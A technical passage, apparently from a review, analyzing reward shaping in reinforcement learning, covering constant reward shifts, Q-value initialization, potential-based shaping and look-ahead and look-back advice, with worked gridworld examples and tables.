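Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, derived this from the values to be learned. Adding a constant c to every reward moves every optimal Q-value by c/(1 − γ), but the learner still starts near zero, so its starting values are too low after a positive shift and too high after a negative one. Sun and colleagues use negative shifts to encourage exploration. They use positive shifts when an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, because it can't test its guesses there and does better with actions that the recordings cover. In a grid where only reaching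 the goal gave a reward, Q-learning with a negative shift learned faster than Q-learning with a bonus for rarely visited states. An agent must visit a state before it can receive that bonus, whereas the shift makes untried actions look better from the start.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, used a shift computed from reward statistics to make a neural network explore more while it learned to control the population size of a genetic algorithm. They also found that this network learned better with γ = 1. The formula above doesn't apply in that case, because a constant potential then gives no shaping reward.

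Terminal states cause a more common problem, which Müller and Kudenko point out is missing from the analysis by Sun and colleagues. The potential of a terminal state has to be zero, but a constant shift adds the same amount to the last move as to any other, so the agent can gain or lose by ending the episode early. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9. If the designer adds 0.2 to every reward, an agent that wanders forever collects 2, while an agent one step from the goal gets only 1.2 for entering it. Negative shifts cause the opposite error. Suppose the goal is ten moves away and a pit that ends the episode with a reward of 0 is one move away. After subtracting 0.2 from every reward, walking to the goal is worth about −0.92 and jumping into the pit is worth −0.2. A constant potential of 2, with zero at the terminal states, would instead subtract 2 on the last move,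 whether into the goal or into the pit. Walking to the goal is then worth −1.61 and jumping into the pit −2, so the goal is better by 0.39, as in the original task.

This corrected version also shows that the two remedies of Koenig and Simmons are the same. Suppose a task gives a reward of γ/(1 − γ) at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and every state except the goal has a potential of 1/(1 − γ). With shaping, the reward is −1 for each ordinary move and γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ) = −1 for the last move. So penalizing every move is the same as rewarding the goal and adding this potential. Scaling all rewards and starting values by the same factor doesn't change which entry is highest. An ε-greedy learner with a penalty of 1 per move and a table of zeros therefore behaves exactly like one with a goal reward of 1 whose table starts at 1/γ, just above the largest return it can get.

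Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared the two kinds of reward on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, and the step penalty led to faster learning. They relate this partly to the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, which was 0.0485 with the penalty and 0.0024 with the goal reward. But multiplying the goal reward by 20 would produce nearly the same gap without changing any choice made by an ε-greedy agent whose table starts at zero. The difference in optimism therefore better explains the result for this pair of rewards.

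### When the first update raises an entry

Before the agent has found the goal, its exploration depends more on whether a first try raises or lowers an action's starting value than on how that value compares with the final one. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2006), in *Reward function and initial values*, analyzed this for tasks where every ordinary move gives the same reward r∞ and every entry starts at Q_init. The target of the first update is r∞ + γQ_init, which leaves the entry unchanged if Q_init equals r∞/(1 − γ), the return for wandering forever. If Q_init is higher, actions lose value once tried, so the agent explores systematically. If it is lower, they gain value and the agent keeps repeating them, which Matignon and colleagues call "moving round in circles". If the two are equal, the agent moves at random.

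In a 20×20 maze, agents that started above the line found the goal sooner in the first trials, but later took longer routes because they were still exploring. Matignon and colleagues report no runs from below the line because those agents took too long to reach the goal. Agents learned fastest with a table that started very slightly above the line, with values that rose towards the goal by at most 0.001. Although Matignon and colleagues warn against shaping rewards, starting from this table is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the same small rise as the potential.

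Müller and Kudenko extended the comparison to shaped rewards. A first try raises an entry if

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q_init

and lowers it if the left side is smaller. Ideally, moves to a higher potential should raise their entries, moves to a lower potential should lower them, and standing still should not raise them. An ε-greedy agent then repeats good moves as soon as it has found them, without trying all the others. Whether this happens depends on the task's reward and the starting values as well as on the potential.

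Even with a perfect potential, learning can depend on the starting Q-values. Müller and Kudenko used the best attainable return, V∗, as the potential in a 25×25 grid where only reaching the goal gave a reward. With this potential, the shaped reward is zero for optimal moves and negative for all others. They tried four starting values, with a learning rate of 0.1 and random moves 5 per cent of the time. Agents that started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Those that started at zero improved quickly but took much longer to become stable, because an optimal move's value stayed at zero, the same as the value of untried moves. The fourth starting value, printed as 0.01, solved this problem.

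That last value was almost certainly meant to be −0.01. Müller and Kudenko argue for a starting value just below zero, and they call theirs pessimistic about the optimal actions, whose value is zero. A start of 0.01 would be optimistic. With γ = 0.95, which they used in their other grid experiments, the first try of an optimal move would lower its entry from 0.01 to 0.00995, and the agent would turn to the untried moves. From −0.01, the same move raises its entry to −0.00995, and the agent repeats it. All suboptimal moves in the grid, including bumps into the outer wall, lower their entries from −0.01, as they should.

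The same calculation explains the two failures. From a start of −1, any shaped reward above −0.05 raises an entry. A step away from the goal earns more than −0.05 in every cell 15 or more moves from the goal, which is 505 of the 625 cells, so in those cells a wrong move looks better than an untried one. From a start of 1, the agent has to lower all its entries, but a typical early update lowers an entry by only half a per cent. The table has about 2,500 entries, so 100,000 steps allow some 40 updates each, far too few to bring them down to zero.

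### Shifting the potential

Instead of changing the table, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r∞

This adds b to the reward of every move except the last. The starting value and the ordinary reward then cancel out, so a first try raises a table entry exactly when γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is positive.

The effect is easier to see in the equivalent starting values, Q_init + Φ_b(s), which work out as

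Φ(s) + r∞/(1 − γ)

The shift replaces the learner's own starting value with the threshold identified by Matignon and colleagues. The potential is then added to that threshold, as in their best maze runs.

The last move of an episode needs separate treatment. Entering the goal should raise an entry, and ending the episode anywhere else should lower it. Müller and Kudenko compare the shaped reward with (1 − γ)Q_init here too. But a terminal state contributes no value to the target, so the right comparison is with Q_init itself. If the goal pays r_g, both requirements hold when

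r∞ − Q_init < Φ(s) < r_g − Q_init

With either version, the potentials must lie within a range of width r_g − r∞. This width is 1 if only reaching the goal gives a reward, and zero if every move has the same penalty. Scaling the potential therefore can't make up for badly chosen starting values.

Small differences in potential also cause difficulty, because when the potentials are positive, discounting makes the shaping reward negative for any improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by using 32 raised to the power Φ(s) as the potential. The shaping reward is then positive for any improvement in Φ above a fixed threshold, about 0.015 for γ = 0.95. In a 25×25 grid where Φ rises evenly from 0 to 1 on the way to the goal, each step adds about 0.021, so its shaping reward is positive. If Φ itself were the potential, steps towards the goal would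 have a negative shaping reward over roughly the last 60 per cent of the route.

They tested the shift in a gridworld with a potential based on the distance to the goal, starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and five runs per setting. When the agents were rewarded only for reaching the goal, they learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting value. The matching values of b were −0.05, 0 and 0.05. By the equivalence, the three successful combinations are the same learner, which explains why they all worked but also means that they provide less evidence than three independent successes would.

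When every step gave a reward of −1, agents with the matching shift were again the only ones to reach the optimal policy, but they did so only in some runs. Here b is about 1, which lowers all the potentials by about 20. Any move that ends an episode then earns a shaping reward of around 20. Müller and Kudenko treated the time limit of 250 steps as a true ending, so agents could earn this reward in whatever cell they were in when time ran out. Some agents kept going back to such a cell. Keeping the potential and the value of the next state in the update when time ran out would have removed this reward.

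### Cart Pole and Mountain Car

Müller and Kudenko also tried the shift with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network. Their untrained networks gave Q-values between about −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, accounting for these values would change b by at most 0.01. They ignored this small correction, partly because a network's values for unvisited states can change throughout training. The shifts they tested were much larger. They did ten training runs for each setting.

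In Cart Pole, the agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole, and gets a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls, the cart leaves the track or 500 steps have passed. The potential was higher the more upright the pole was. According to the theory, b should be about −1 to offset the reward. Every tested b of zero or below led to faster learning and a better final policy than no shaping, and every positive b led to almost complete failure.

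The result was in the predicted direction, but the exact value of b made little difference. The last move offers a simpler explanation for the failures. With b = 1, for example, the shift adds 100 to the shaping reward for letting the pole fall, while the task reward for keeping it up another step is 1. Like the lava in the maze, this misleads an agent early in training.

In Mountain Car, a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to reach the top of a hill. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode stops after 200 steps. The potential was the car's speed, which is only a rough guide because the car has to slow down each time it turns. Only b = 0 and b = 1 produced policies that solved the task reliably, and b = 1, the value recommended by the theory, produced the best ones. The agents didn't get stuck the way some had in the gridworld. But in this task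 a positive b also adds a large shaping reward for reaching the top, so the test can't separate the effect of that reward from the effect of correcting the ordinary steps.

### Potentials for a learner that plans

R-max explores only through optimism. It estimates transition probabilities and rewards from experience and plans with this model. If it has tried an action too few times in a state, it assumes that the action leads to the highest possible return. The resulting plans either do well or lead the agent to try one of these unfamiliar actions.

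Starting values have no lasting effect on such a learner, because it recomputes its Q-values from the model. Shaping rewards for familiar transitions don't change its plans either, as they lower the value of all the options in a state equally. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov (2008), in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore redefined shaping for learners that use a model. A potential can make a difference through the value that the learner assumes for unfamiliar actions. If it assumes Φ(s) instead of the highest return possible, it stays optimistic as long as

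Φ(s) ≥ V∗(s)

in every state. In a maze where each move costs 1, minus the number of moves needed if there were no walls is such a potential, since walls can only make the route longer. An agent that knows a route of 30 moves can then ignore any detour that would take 40 moves even without walls. Grześ and Kudenko based a version of R-max on a similar idea, in which the agent learns the potential as it goes, assuming free space wherever it has no other information.

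A potential that is too low is riskier for R-max than for an ε-greedy learner. If the entrance to a shortcut has a potential below its true value, R-max may settle on a longer route and never try the shortcut, because it takes no random actions that could correct the error.

### When predicted Q-values reduce regret

A learner can also start from predictions of individual Q-values, for example from a simulator or a similar earlier task. Golowich and Moitra (2021), in *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, asked when such predictions provably reduce regret, which is the reward an agent loses while learning, compared with acting optimally throughout. They studied tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Without predictions, the best guarantees on regret after T steps grow with √(SAT), ignoring H and logarithmic factors.

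Golowich and Moitra's main condition is that the predicted value of the best action is never below its true value. The prediction can then mislead the agent only by being too high. The entries where this could happen form a set F, which contains every suboptimal action with a predicted value of at least V∗(s) and every optimal action with a predicted value above V∗(s). Under this condition, the number of entries in F replaces SA in the bound, again leaving aside factors of H. If F becomes a hundred times smaller, the bound becomes ten times smaller. Predictions for suboptimal actions can be far too low without making the bound worse.

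The condition is necessary for this kind of improvement, as the choice between left and right shows. Suppose the predictions are 0.1 for left, which is correct, and 0.05 for right, which actually gives a reward of 1. An agent that trusts them always goes left and loses 0.9 each time. Golowich and Moitra's algorithm therefore does more than start Q-learning at the predictions. It keeps upper and lower limits on each value, corrects predictions that fall outside them, and can begin with a period of exploration that doesn't use the predictions. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls the length of this period. If λ falls from 1 to 0.01, the bound's term for reward lost to exploration becomes ten times smaller when the predictions are good, but the bound for arbitrary predictions becomes ten times larger.

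This theorem barely helps with a potential that depends only on the state. Such a potential predicts the same value for all the actions in a state, and the condition requires this value to be at least V∗(s). Every suboptimal action then belongs to F, so F is nearly as large as the whole table. F can be much smaller only if the predictions differ between the actions in a state.

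## Look-ahead advice: potentials over states and actions

A potential over states, even a perfect one, raises or lowers all the actions in a state together, so the agent still has to learn by trial which action is better. In the example with the states A, B and G, the best attainable returns are 0.9 from A and 1 from B. A greedy Q-learner that starts with these values for both actions has no reason to prefer right to left on its first visit to either state. If it breaks ties at random, its first trip from A to G takes 3.6 moves on average, although two are enough. If each action started at its own optimal Q-value, which is 0.81 for going left in either state, the agent would take the shortest route at once.

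Designers often have direct knowledge about actions. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, give the example of balancing a pole on a cart, where an expert can sensibly advise pushing the cart towards the side to which the pole leans without knowing what state each push produces. Expressing the same rule as a state potential would require that knowledge. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended potentials to state-action pairs, Φ(s, a), so that a designer can recommend one action over another.

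A fixed bonus for each recommended action would be simpler but can change the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues gave agents extra reward for every move right or down in a 20×20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The agents took longer to finish their episodes as training went on because they learned to move in a cycle, as the simulated bicycle had. Jenner and colleagues' uniqueness result implies that a bonus that depends only on the state, the action and the next state is safe in general only if it comes from a state potential. Such a bonus is the same for all actions that lead from a given state to the same next state.

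### The next action enters the reward

Look-ahead advice gets around this limit by also using the agent's next action, a′:

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Look-ahead advice is so named because the learner must look ahead to its next action before it can compute the reward for the current step. When the episode ends, there is no next action, and the potential is zero. Wiewiora and colleagues also proposed look-back advice, which uses the previous state-action pair, and compared the two methods in gridworlds.

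Suppose the designer of the A-B-G example discourages the agent from turning back in B by setting Φ(B, left) = −1 and all other potentials to zero. A move from A to B then earns an extra reward of 0 if the agent goes right next, and 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 if it goes left. An agent that goes left or right with equal probability in B gets an average extra reward of −0.45 for the same move. As Harutyunyan and colleagues point out, the extra reward now depends on the agent's policy as well as on the transition. With a state potential, it would depend only on the transition, so the designer could compute it in advance.

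The sum over a path still telescopes. After N steps, the advice has added

γᴺΦ(s_N, a_N) − Φ(s₀, a₀)

to the return. The first term vanishes over an endless run if the potentials stay within fixed limits, and it is zero at the end of an episode. An agent that takes action a in state s and then follows some fixed policy therefore loses Φ(s, a) in total, whatever that policy is. The best way to continue after taking a is the same as before, and

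Q∗_shaped(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

A state potential subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, which preserves the ranking of the actions. The ranking can change with a state-action potential because the amount can differ between actions.

### A warning that makes the wrong action look best

In state B, the optimal Q-values are 0.81 for going left and 1 for going right. The warning raises the value of going left to 0.81 − (−1) = 1.81 and leaves the value of going right at 1. A greedy agent in B now goes left, which the designer advised against.

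This happens because the learner credits the two parts of the advice to different entries. An agent that moves from A to B and then turns back receives −0.9 for the first move and +1 for the second. These rewards cancel after discounting, but the −0.9 affects the entry for going right in A, while the +1 affects the entry for going left in B. When the agent chooses an action in B, it compares only the entries for B, so its choice is influenced by the +1 compensation but not by the −0.9 warning.

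The value of 1.81 assumes that the agent goes left once and then heads for the goal. Sarsa estimates the value of what the agent actually does, so if the agent keeps turning back, left has a smaller lead, about 0.17 with ε = 0.1. The agent then reaches the goal only when a random action takes it there, which takes about 41 moves from A on average.

Wiewiora and colleagues solved this by changing how the agent chooses. Under the biased greedy policy, the agent takes the action with the highest sum of Q-value and potential:

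π(s) = argmaxₐ [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a) ]

In B, the sums are 1.81 − 1 = 0.81 for left and 1 + 0 = 1 for right. These are the original optimal Q-values, so the agent goes right. If it still takes random actions with ε = 0.1, the trip from A now takes about 2.2 moves.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, write the rule for state potentials in the same form, although adding Φ(s) doesn't affect the choice of action. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, describe the requirement for action potentials as removing the potential from the final Q-values. Since the learned values are too low by Φ(s, a), removing the potential here means adding it. Adding it only at the end of training would waste the advice, because until then the agent would explore with a preference for the actions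 that the designer had warned against.

### Changing both the reward and the choice

Look-ahead advice has to modify both the reward and action selection, although Bahrpeyma writes that action-dependent advice must modify action selection rather than the reward. The table shows why, using two pieces of advice about state B, the earlier, correct warning against left and a mistaken recommendation of left with Φ(B, left) = 0.5. It gives the values that a greedy agent would compare in B, calculated from the optimal Q-values.

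| What the advice changes | Correct warning, Φ(B, left) = −1 | Mistaken recommendation, Φ(B, left) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | left 1.81, right 1 | left 0.31, right 1 |
| Action selection only | left −0.19, right 1 | left 1.31, right 1 |
| Both | left 0.81, right 1 | left 0.81, right 1 |

If the advice changes only the reward, the correct warning sends the agent the wrong way and the mistaken recommendation does no harm. If it changes only action selection, the agent follows the advice forever, even when it is bad. Any potential for left above 0.19 would keep the agent away from the goal. With both changes, the bias influences the agent at the start, and the rewards gradually lead it to learn Q-values that offset the bias.

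Some methods change only action selection. Behboudian and colleagues mention heuristically accelerated Q-learning, which adds a heuristic function to the Q-values when the agent chooses an action. Their own method adds a similar bias but shrinks it to zero during training, so that bad advice cannot have a lasting effect.

### Equivalence to starting at Φ(s, a)

Wiewiora and colleagues' construction is equivalent to a change in starting values, as it was for state potentials. Compare two Sarsa learners. The advised learner starts from a table Q₀, receives look-ahead advice and chooses its actions according to Q + Φ. The initialized learner starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s, a), receives only the task reward and chooses according to its own table, Q′. At the start,

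Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

for every pair. Suppose this still holds after some number of shared experiences. When the next one arrives, the TD errors are

δ = r + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

δ′ = r + γQ′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

Substituting Q + Φ for Q′ in the second line gives the first line, so the errors are equal. Both learners add the same amount to the same entry, so their tables still differ by exactly Φ(s, a).

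Both learners also choose actions in the same way, because they base their choices on the same numbers. Wiewiora's theorem for state potentials needed an advantage-based policy, since the shaped learner's values were lower than the other learner's by Φ(s). Here the advised learner adds the potential back before choosing, so it doesn't need this condition. Even a rule that picks actions in proportion to their values gives both learners the same probabilities. The argument about histories from the state-potential case then extends the result from a shared sequence of experiences to the whole learning process.

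### The next action in Q-learning

Q-learning needs more care. Wiewiora's original proof moved Φ(s′) outside the maximum over next actions because it was the same for all of them. Φ(s′, a′) can differ between actions, so it has to stay inside. The initialized learner's target is

r + γ max_b [ Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′, b) ]

Let a∗ be the action that attains this maximum, which is the biased greedy action in s′. The advised learner makes the same update only if its TD error is

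r + γΦ(s′, a∗) − Φ(s, a) + γQ(s′, a∗) − Q(s, a)

So a∗ has to appear both in the advice and in the Q-value that the learner looks up for the next state. A programmer who adds look-ahead advice to an existing Q-learner may well get this wrong by using the potential of the action that the agent performs next and keeping the ordinary maximum over Q-values.

In the example, this mistake undoes the benefit of the biased policy. Suppose the learner has found the correct shaped values for B, 1.81 for left and 1 for right, and the agent goes right in B as it should. After a move from A to B, the advice then uses the potential for right, 0, but the ordinary maximum is the value for left, 1.81. The target for going right in A is therefore 0.9 × 1.81 = 1.63 instead of 0.9. When the agent next explores left in B, it arrives in A, whose value is now too high, so the entry for left in B rises. If the agent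 kept going right, that entry would rise towards 5.3. Once it passes 2, its sum with the potential is above 1, and even the biased greedy agent turns back. The advice for moving from A to B then becomes −0.9, the values fall, and the agent goes right again, so it never settles on either action.

Using a∗ also makes the reward depend on the current table, so Q-learning with look-ahead advice has to compute the reward inside the learner at each update. By contrast, a designer can compute a state-based shaping reward outside the learner, as if it came from the environment. When the agent explores, its next action may differ from a∗.

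With the correct update, the equivalence also explains why bad advice doesn't permanently affect Q-learning. Under the usual conditions, the initialized learner converges to the optimal Q-values from any starting table. Its table always equals the advised learner's Q + Φ, so the biased greedy policy, which chooses the action with the highest Q + Φ, ends up optimal.

Bad advice can still waste a lot of time before then. Without advice, an ε-greedy Q-learner with ε = 0.1 and an initial table of zeros needs 6 moves on average for its first trip from A to G. The warning against left in B reduces this to 3.2. If the designer instead warns against right in B, with Φ(B, right) = −1 and no other potentials, the first trip takes 60 moves on average, because the agent keeps going left in B until a random action takes it to the goal.

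### A potential on one recommended action

Harutyunyan and colleagues give another example of advice that seems to backfire. An expert wants to encourage action a in state s, and so sets Φ(s, a) = 1 and leaves all other potentials at zero. Without discounting, an agent that takes the recommended action receives

0 − 1 = −1

unless it repeats the same action in the same state immediately afterwards. The advice appears to punish the agent for following it. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the expert could prevent this by also assigning potentials to the pairs that come next, but would then need to know where the action leads. They propose learning a potential during training instead.

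The biased greedy policy already solves the problem for the agent's choice of action. Suppose all Q-values start at zero, the task has given no reward yet, and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first visit, the recommended action has a sum of 0 + 1 = 1 and the others have sums of 0, so the agent takes it. The reward of −1 lowers its Q-value to −0.5, which leaves a sum of 0.5. After another try, the Q-value is −0.75 and the sum is 0.25. The recommended action stays ahead by a shrinking margin until another action turns out to be better. A learner that instead starts this action's Q-value at 1 goes through the same values of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The penalty is the amount by which that starting value exceeded the return the agent has found so far.

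The encouragement is therefore temporary, which it must be for wrong advice to wear off. It wears off slowly in this example because the sum approaches zero without falling below the other actions' values, which are zero. If the task only rewards reaching the goal, a greedy agent may follow a wrong recommendation indefinitely. A penalty for every move would push the sum below the values of untried actions and make the agent try something else.

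Harutyunyan and colleagues' example does show that the extra reward looks nothing like the bonus the expert had in mind. An agent that chooses by Q-values alone would be discouraged from taking the recommended action, and this may have affected one of their experiments. In the cart and pole task, they tested a fixed potential of 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole leaned and 0 for pushing the other way. They ran 50 agents per condition, each for 100 episodes of up to 10,000 steps.

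| Agents | γ | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.8 | 3,122 |
| Fixed action potential | 0.8 | 66 |
| Fixed action potential | 0.99 | 3,963 |

Harutyunyan and colleagues call this setup the closest to Wiewiora's look-ahead advice, but they describe action selection only as ε-greedy. If the agents chose without the bias, the advice made the recommended push look worse by 0.1. With γ = 0.8 and a penalty of 1 for dropping the pole, the penalty for a fall a dozen steps away is discounted to less than 0.1, so the agents would often have preferred the wrong push until it was too late to recover. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty is more than 0.1 even for a fall 200 steps away. An unbiased choice would explain both the collapse and its dependence on γ, so the potential's poor result at γ = 0.8 is weak evidence against look-ahead advice with a biased policy.

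### What is left for a table learner

For a tabular learner, look-ahead advice can do more than a state potential but no more than Q-value initialization. A state potential provides one number per state, while a state-action potential provides one per state-action pair. A designer can choose these numbers freely, and so can reproduce the effect of any initial Q-table. If the potential equals the optimal Q-values and the table starts at zero, the biased greedy agent acts optimally from its first move, and each Q-learning update leaves the table unchanged on average.

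Initializing the Q-table with the potential gives the same behaviour as look-ahead advice with less work. The agent can use an ordinary policy, and the program doesn't have to find the biased greedy action for each update. The designer can also discard the potential once training starts, whereas an advised agent needs it for as long as it acts, because its Q-values alone may favour the wrong actions even after learning has finished. Look-ahead advice is more useful for learners without a table, such as the policy-gradient methods to which Xiao and colleagues adapted it.

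## Look-back advice and the 2003 experiments

Look-ahead advice depends on the agent's next action and needs the biased greedy policy to work as intended. The second method that Wiewiora and colleagues proposed, look-back advice, avoids both complications by using the previous state-action pair. If the agent took action a⁻ in state s⁻ and now takes action a in state s, it receives the extra reward

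F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s⁻, a⁻)/γ

On the first step of an episode there is no previous pair, so the second term is zero.

In the A-B-G example with the warning Φ(B, left) = −1, an agent that goes from A to B, turns back and then acts in A receives extra rewards of 0, −1 and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. The penalty applies to turning back, which the designer wanted to discourage, and the next reward offsets it. Look-ahead advice instead penalized the move from A to B.

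### The shift in Q-values

Write Φₜ for the potential of the state-action pair at step t. From step t onwards, the discounted extra rewards are

[Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁/γ] + γ[Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ/γ] + γ²[Φₜ₊₂ − Φₜ₊₁/γ] + …

Over an endless run, everything cancels except −Φₜ₋₁/γ, provided the potentials stay within fixed limits. This remainder depends only on what the agent did before step t. Averaged over all the ways the agent can arrive in s, the expected return becomes

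Q_back(s, a) = Qᵖ(s, a) − E[Φ(s⁻, a⁻) | s]/γ

where Qᵖ is the expected return without advice under the agent's own policy.

The average does not depend on a because the agent reaches the current state before it chooses a. If its policy depends only on the current state, the action it chose gives no further information about how it got there. In Bayes' rule, the probability of choosing a appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. *RUDDER* (2018), which introduces a method for tasks with delayed rewards, proves this step for a reward of the same form.

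The values of all actions in a state therefore shift by the same amount, as with a state potential. This shift does not affect advantage-based policies, so the designer does not need to change how actions are selected.

The size of the shift depends on the agent's behaviour. With the warning above, if an agent goes right 95 per cent of the time, 4.75 per cent of its visits to A come from B, counting the start of each episode as a visit. The shift in A is 0.0475/0.9, or about 0.05. For an agent that moves at random, the share is 25 per cent and the shift is 0.28.

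Wiewiora and colleagues therefore recommended look-back advice only for on-policy methods such as Sarsa, which estimate the value of the agent's own behaviour. Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy, but the deductions in its rewards would still depend on the agent's exploration. Learning from another agent's recorded experience causes the same problem, because the deductions depend on that agent's behaviour. Even Sarsa's target values change during learning, since the shift changes as the policy improves.

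Episodes that end need an extra rule, because the agent receives the potential of its last action and no later step cancels it. Suppose one action ends the episode with a task reward of 0 and has a potential of 2, while another ends it with a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0. The first then looks better. *RUDDER* points out that adding one new final state to the task solves this kind of problem. The step into the new state cancels the last potential. Leaving Φ(s, a) out of the last reward has the same effect on the return.

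### No starting table gives the same updates

Look-ahead advice has the same effect as a change in starting values. Look-back advice doesn't, as a short run shows. Keep the warning against left in B, start the advised Sarsa learner's table at zero, and let the agent go left, right, left, left and right from A:

| Step | Look-back reward | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Left in A, stays in A | 0 | 0 |
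| 2. Right in A, to B | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Left in B, to A | −1 | −1 |
| 4. Left in A, stays in A | 1.11 | 1.11 |

In both step 1 and step 4, the agent goes left in A, stays there, gets no task reward and goes right next. If a learner without advice matched the advised learner's first three errors, its errors at steps 1 and 2 would be zero. Its entries for A would therefore not change before step 4, and its error there would also be zero. The advised learner's error at step 4 is 1.11, so no fixed starting table can reproduce all four updates.

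A larger table can. Suppose the learner treats the previous pair as part of the current state, so that it has separate entries for being in A after turning back from B and for being in A at the start of an episode. Define the potential of such an extended state as

U = Φ(s⁻, a⁻)/γ

The ordinary shaping reward γU′ − U then equals the look-back reward. Wiewiora's theorem applies, so the learner behaves as if every Q-value had started higher by U.

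*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves a more general result for a class of schemes that give the agent a bonus and subtract it at a later step. Every scheme in this class is equivalent to potential-based shaping and preserves the optimal policies. Look-back advice seems to be the case that subtracts the bonus after one step.

### Convergence

These results concern the returns in the advised task. Wiewiora and colleagues had no proof that a learner with an ordinary table would converge to the right policy, and later work has not clearly filled this gap. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) call a proposition about the look-back formula a "convergence guarantee" and restrict it to on-policy training. It states only that the optimal policy stays optimal. Xiao and colleagues proved a convergence result for actor-critic methods. They wrote out the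 proof for look-ahead advice and stated that the look-back case is similar.

No general proof is possible for one-step tabular Sarsa, because bad advice can keep the agent from settling on the optimal policy. Suppose the designer mistakenly recommends turning back, with Φ(B, left) = 0.5. An agent that turns back gains 0.5 and loses 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 on its next step, which cancels the gain after discounting. But one-step Sarsa updates the entry for left in B using only the immediate reward and the current entry for the next action in A. That entry averages over all arrivals in A. If the agent usually goes right in B, more than 95 per cent of these arrivals involve no deduction, so the entry hardly reflects the 0.56 deduction.

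With ε = 0.1, the entry for left in B then approaches 1.29, while the entry for right is 1, so the agent switches to left. About 90 per cent of its arrivals in A now come from B, and A's entries reflect the full deduction. If the agent kept choosing left, the entry for left would fall to 0.29, so it eventually switches back to right. Reducing exploration doesn't prevent this switching, because if the agent settled on right and ε shrank to zero, the entry for left would approach 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31, which is still above 1.

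The formula for Q_back correctly gives the average return, but one-step Sarsa does not estimate that return because its update assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. As *RUDDER* notes, the look-back reward also depends on the previous state and action.

Eligibility traces reduce the error, because they let the deduction in A directly change the entry for the action that caused it. The table gives the value to which Sarsa(λ) would bring left in B if the agent kept going right 95 per cent of the time:

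| λ | Entry for left in B (right is 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

At λ = 1 the learner uses complete returns, and the entry has the same value as it would without advice. In this example, the wrong advice stops misleading the agent once λ is above about 0.6.

### The gridworld

Wiewiora and colleagues compared the two methods in a 10×10 gridworld. Each step gave a reward of −1, and moves succeeded with probability 0.8. The agents used Sarsa with a learning rate of 0.02 and ε = 0.1. The advice concerned state values, the choice of action, or both.

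The description of the 2003 experiments seems to contain two errors. The value potential has the wrong sign, which would favour cells farther from the goal, and the moves described as preferred don't match the goal's position. The second error is probably only in the text, because agents given look-ahead advice on actions started with an optimal policy. The first is probably a misprint too. The calculations below assume potentials that favour cells near the goal and moves towards it.

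Each method failed with one kind of advice. With look-ahead advice on actions alone, the agent began with the optimal policy and later abandoned it. The equivalence to Q-value initialization explains why. If preferred moves have a potential of 1, other moves have a potential of 0, and there is no discounting, the agent behaves as if its Q-values started at 1 for preferred moves and 0 for the rest. These values rank the moves correctly, but they are all far too high. If the goal is in a corner, the farthest cell is 18 steps away, and its true value is about −18/0.8 = −22.5.

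Each try of a preferred move lowers its value by roughly 0.02, since each step gives a reward of −1 and the next cell's values are about as inflated as the current cell's. After about 50 tries, the preferred move loses its lead, and the agent starts trying the moves it was advised against. The values take more than a thousand further tries to fall to about −22.5, and until then optimism makes the agent try all the moves.

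Advice on values corrects the overall level of the Q-values but doesn't distinguish between the actions in a cell. With advice on both values and actions, the agent effectively starts close to the optimal Q-values and has little left to learn.

### Why look-back advice on values fails

If the potential depends only on the state, the look-back reward is Φ(s) − Φ(s⁻)/γ, which doesn't depend on the current action. It reflects whether the agent's previous step was good, but Sarsa adds it to the Q-value for the current step.

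For example, let the potential be minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, so that a step towards the goal raises it by 1.25. An agent has just tried to move and stayed where it was, 10 steps from the goal. It then steps forward, back, forward and forward again. Without discounting, its total rewards, including the −1 for each step, are:

| Move | Distance to goal | Ordinary shaping | Look-back advice |
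|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 10 to 9 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Back | 9 to 10 | −2.25 | 0.25 |
| Forward | 10 to 9 | 0.25 | −2.25 |
| Forward | 9 to 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With look-back advice, the step back earns 0.25 and the step that corrects it earns −2.25.

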